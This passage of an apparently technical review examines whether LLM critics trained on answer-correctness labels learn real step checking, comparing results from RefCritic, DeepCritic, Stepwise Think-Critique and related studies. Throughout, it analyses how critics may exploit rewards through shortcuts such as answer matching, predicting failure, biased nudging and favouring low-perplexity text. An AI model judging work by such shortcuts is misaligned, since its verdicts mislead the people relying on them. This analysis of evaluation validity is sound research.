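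Their early trials on GSM8K also show why a reward for useful feedback can't replace the verdict reward. When they rewarded only right revised answers, or only improvement over the first answer, the critics became too cautious, protecting right answers but fixing few wrong ones. A reward of 1 for a corrected answer and 0.2 for a right answer left intact made the critics too aggressive, so the solver spoiled more right answers. With each reward, the critics' verdicts improved on either right or wrong solutions and got worse on the other kind. A critic can evidently earn some of this reward by habitually encouraging or discouraging changes.

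### Critics that learn to solve

Training a model to judge solutions can also teach it to solve problems, which makes answer matching more effective. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen2.5 models judge their own answers to competition-style problems and rewarded only verdicts that matched the outcome label. They dropped problems on which every attempt failed and put equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each training batch. For comparison, they also trained the same models, for the same number of training steps, to solve problems. All the models then judged solutions written by a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1.

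| Model | Verdict accuracy before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The models trained only to judge answers solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them. Over six benchmarks, the 1.5B model averaged 21.7% after training to judge and 20.2% after training to solve. The 7B model averaged 38.4% after training to judge and 38.9% after training to solve, and it used about a quarter as many tokens after training to judge. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to verify improves reasoning. The scores would be much the same if the models had learned to work out each answer themselves because that was the easiest way to earn the reward.

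Training the 7B model to solve problems improved its verdicts nearly as much as training it to judge solutions did, which is consistent with answer matching. The 1.5B model became about equally good at solving under either kind of training, but only training to judge improved its verdicts, so it must have learned something besides solving. It may have learned to check steps, or merely to give a clear verdict in the required form.

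The critic may not have had any steps to check. The paper divides the solver's output into a reasoning trace z and a final prediction y, and describes the critic's input as the problem and y. If y is only the final answer, the critic could do little except solve the problem itself or guess from how plausible the answer looked. But the paper also calls y a candidate solution, which could include the steps.

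Chen and colleagues ran one test in which the models saw flawed steps. GPT-4.1 rewrote the first steps of solutions to 1,545 problems and inserted mistakes, and each model had to continue from there. The model trained to judge reached the right answer more often than the untrained model or the one trained to solve. This doesn't show that it noticed the mistakes, because a model that ignored the given steps and started again would also succeed.

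### Finding the wrong step without step labels

RefCritic provides the best evidence that outcome labels can teach a critic to locate errors. After the imitation stage, Tang and colleagues trained each critic for 600 steps with the verdict reward alone, then for 300 steps with the revision reward added. The training problems came from a set of about 120,000, from which the team had removed those the solver always or never got right. Neither reward depended on a step number. Because the critics wrote ordinary prose, another model read each critique and extracted the number of the step the critic had rejected.

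DeepCritic is a useful comparison because its reward does depend on the step number. Yang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate 4,500 long critiques that were written by a 72B model and agreed with human step labels. They then trained two copies with reinforcement learning, one using human labels from PRM800K and the other using Monte Carlo step labels. The table gives ProcessBench scores for both studies. Its last row is the ceiling calculated earlier for a critic that accepts every solution with a right answer and locates every error in the rest.

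| Critic | MATH | Omni-MATH | Average of four subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, before training | 52.6 | 41.3 | 49.7 |
| RefCritic built on it | 71.2 | 58.1 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B version, before training | 76.2 | 59.6 | 68.8 |
| RefCritic built on it | 82.0 | 67.6 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 36.6 | 25.9 | 32.7 |
| DeepCritic, imitation only | 61.2 | 43.0 | 52.4 |
| DeepCritic, Monte Carlo step labels | 65.9 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
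| DeepCritic, human step labels | 72.9 | 57.2 | 66.3 |
| Ceiling for trusting every right answer | 91.4 | 79.4 | 88.8 |

RefCritic improved on one starting model by 18 points and on the other by 8. A critic that compared only final answers and picked a step at random would average about 21, so both versions of RefCritic must get information from within the solution. However, both score well below the 68 and 77 they could have reached while accepting every flawed solution that ended in the right answer.

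We also can't tell how much of the gain came from the outcome reward, because Tang and colleagues give no ProcessBench score for RefCritic after imitation alone. In DeepCritic, imitation accounts for about 20 of the 34 points gained by the better version. Imitation may have contributed less to RefCritic, since critiques by the Qwen-based version still averaged under 500 tokens after that stage and grew to about 3,500 during reinforcement learning. Longer critiques leave more room both to check each step and to solve the whole problem.

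The results don't show that outcome labels are better than step labels, although Tang and colleagues emphasise that RefCritic beats critics trained on step labels. The DeepCritic model in their comparison is half the size of RefCritic. They also list a score of 56.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, but that is the score of the older PRM trained on PRM800K. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 72.2 in FuturixAI's test, higher than the Qwen-based RefCritic.

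Yang and colleagues' two label sources are hard to compare too, because 40,700 training examples had human labels and only 14,200 had Monte Carlo labels. The human labels' advantage was largest on MATH, at 7.0 points, compared with 3.3 to 3.7 on the other three subsets. PRM800K consists of MATH problems, so familiarity with the problems probably explains part of the larger gap. Still, the Monte Carlo labels raised the average by almost 10 points over imitation. Labels derived from final answers can therefore help a critic locate errors, at least if it has already learned from human step labels.

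Even when a critic is rewarded for giving the right step number, its explanation can be wrong. Yang and colleagues illustrate DeepCritic's progress with a problem about four consecutive positive even integers whose sum is a perfect square. The solution calls the first integer x, writes 4x + 12 = y², and claims that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The untrained model approved this step. DeepCritic rejected it after a long analysis, objecting that y only has to be even. But the claim is true because x is even, so y² leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 8. That makes y twice an odd number, and both y − 2 and y + 2 multiples of 4. In the smallest case, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, they are 4 and 8. The solution doesn't justify its claim, so an annotator could reasonably mark the step wrong, but DeepCritic's objection is false because it doesn't account for x being even.

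### A reward attached to the last step

*Stepwise Think-Critique* isolates the effect of an outcome reward better than RefCritic does. Its 1.5B model solves a problem and, after each step, writes a short critique and a score of 1 or 0. The team first trained it on 5,056 solutions with step critiques by GPT-5, so it had seen a model's step labels before reinforcement learning. They then trained two versions. Both earned rewards for right answers and correct formatting, and one also earned a reward when its last critique judged the final answer correctly. GPT-5-mini labeled the steps for the test.

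| Version | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Wrong final answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 94.3% | 31.1% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, no critique reward | 93.9% | 31.6% | 21.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with critique reward | 85.1% | 57.3% | 42.6% |

The critique reward raised the share of wrong steps the model caught from 31.6% to 57.3%, while the share of correct steps it accepted fell to 85%. Flagging more steps at random can't explain the whole rise. If the model had flagged a random 9% of the steps it used to accept, its acceptance of correct steps would also have fallen to 85%, but it would have caught only about 38% of the wrong ones. It may instead have become stricter about steps it already found doubtful. In that case, the reward would have changed its threshold for flagging steps without teaching it a new way to check them.

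Ordinary answer matching is unlikely to explain these results, because the critic and the solver are the same model. A critic that compared the solution's answer with its own would nearly always accept. The critic also judges most steps before the solution is finished, so it often has no final answer to compare.

Reachability prediction is harder to rule out. Training credits every critique in a solution when the last verdict is correct. When the model rightly rejects a wrong final answer, training also reinforces its earlier flags, including any on valid steps. The model could so learn to flag steps whenever a solution seems likely to fail, for instance because the problem is hard. The team already has the outcome and step labels for each solution, and could check whether valid steps get more flags when the final answer is wrong.

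The team argues that the model did not exploit its reward, because it rejected 21% of final answers rather than accepting or rejecting all of them. This shows that the model did not always give the same verdict, but it could still have been predicting failure, which would also produce a mix of verdicts.

The step labels are noisy as well. On the AIME 2024 problems, GPT-5-mini marked 19.2% of steps as wrong, while a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.7, marked 10.1%. The reported agreement rates imply that Claude confirmed only about 45% of the errors GPT-5-mini found. But the critic's results hardly depended on which judge supplied the labels. It caught 61.3% of the steps GPT-5-mini marked as wrong and 64.4% of those Claude marked as wrong.

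A larger problem is that this test barely separates good critics from poor ones. The team ran seven public PRMs on the same solutions and chose the best threshold for each PRM on each dataset. Math-Shepherd scored 65.0 and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 65.9, although they differ by about 40 points on ProcessBench. The 1.5B model's score of 67.4 is therefore weak evidence of how well it would locate a first error. The team tried to test the model on ProcessBench, but it was too small to give step numbers reliably in the required form.

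### A preference for predictable text

A critic may also bring a shortcut with it from its original training as a language model. Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectify Evaluation Preference*, studied how *perplexity* affects verdicts. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For n tokens to which the model assigned probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, it is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ).

If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. Text in the model's own style usually has low perplexity.

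The team collected solutions to MATH problems by Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and kept sets of three in which all three models gave the same answer to the same problem. This gave 630 solutions per model, half of them correct. This is also a good test for answer matching, because a critic that only compared answers would treat the three solutions in a set alike, apart from random variation.

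The published accuracy and error balance imply that Qwen2-7B accepted 72% of its own wrong solutions but only 33% of Mistral's, even though the wrong answers were the same. It accepted 94% of its own right solutions and 69% of Mistral's. Its verdicts must have depended on something in the text besides the answer.

To test whether perplexity was involved, Tian and colleagues divided the solutions into ten groups by their perplexity for each critic. In each group, they subtracted the share of right solutions that the critic rejected from the share of wrong solutions that it accepted. For all three critics, this difference fell as perplexity rose, so the critics were more lenient toward text they found predictable.

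The correlation doesn't prove that perplexity caused the leniency. The critic may miss errors in predictable solutions because it would make the same errors. But shared errors wouldn't explain why Qwen2-7B rejected nearly a third of Mistral's correct solutions. These had passed both an answer check and a 72B PRM, so most were presumably sound, although Mistral may have explained its steps less fully. The effect is broader than a preference for the critic's own work, since Mistral was just as lenient toward Qwen's solutions as toward its own.

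None of the three models was specially trained as a critic, so training critics on answer-correctness labels didn't cause their preference for fluent, predictable solutions. Such training might strengthen it, because if these solutions are more often correct in the training data, a critic gets more reward by favouring them.

Tian and colleagues counter the preference by changing how much the critic learns from each critique. If the critic accepts a solution with perplexity P, they multiply the usual learning signal by P/P̄, where P̄ is the average perplexity of accepted solutions. If the critic rejects it, they multiply by P̄/P, where P̄ is the average for rejected solutions. They compute these averages separately for right and wrong solutions. If the average is 2, accepting a solution with perplexity 3 gets a weight of 1.5, and rejecting one with perplexity 1 gets a weight of 2. The critic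 learns most from verdicts that go against its preference, such as accepting a high-perplexity solution or rejecting a low-perplexity one, whether those verdicts are rewarded or penalized.

The team reports less imbalance and better critiques than with standard reinforcement learning. But their reward also gives credit for quoting the first wrong step, using labels from a process reward model, so the result doesn't show whether outcome labels alone would reduce the imbalance. They avoided a plain reward of 1 or 0 because it would push the critic towards accepting solutions. If a rejection earns full credit only when it identifies the exact step, accepting a correct solution is a much easier way to earn full credit.

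### Two readings of the evidence

RefCritic got much better at locating errors, and *Stepwise Think-Critique* caught far more wrong steps with the critique reward than without it. One reading of these results is that answer-correctness labels are enough to teach step checking, because rewarding correct verdicts also reinforces accurate step judgements.

Alternatively, these tests may be too weak to rule out shortcuts. A critic that got better at matching intermediate values or predicting failure would also improve on them, but still accept Solution B.

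The table shows which of the tests described in earlier sections each study included in its main experiments.

| Study | Locating the first error | Right answer, flawed step | Answer hidden or solution cut | Problems the critic cannot solve | Critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCritic | Yes, on ProcessBench | Included, but no separate result | No | No | Scored by the solver's revision |
| *Stepwise Think-Critique* | No; judged every step against a model's labels | No separate result | Partly; judged most steps before the solution was finished | No | Selected examples |
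| DeepCritic | Yes, on ProcessBench and two other benchmarks | Included, but no separate result | No | No | Scored by the solver's revision; selected examples |
| Critique-RL | No | No | No | No | Scored by the solver's revision |
| Learning to self-verify | No | No | Partly; continued from flawed steps, scored by the final answer | No | No |

For errors that lead to a wrong answer, the evidence favours the view that the critic checks the steps. In these cases, the outcome reward reinforces the same verdict that step checking would give, and RefCritic's gains are large. However, imitation may explain a good part of these gains.

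A critic trained on answer-correctness labels may still be taking a shortcut on flawed solutions that reach the right answer. The outcome reward penalises it for rejecting these solutions, so its average score on ProcessBench could rise while it gets worse at spotting their flaws.

Tang and colleagues could check this with their existing critiques by comparing the share of errors the critic located before and after training, separately for solutions with right and wrong answers. If both shares rose by similar amounts, answer matching and reachability prediction would be poor explanations for RefCritic's improvement. If only the share for wrong answers rose, the critic would have learned to look for errors mainly when it expected the answer to be wrong. Also scoring the critic after the imitation stage would show which part of the training caused the change.
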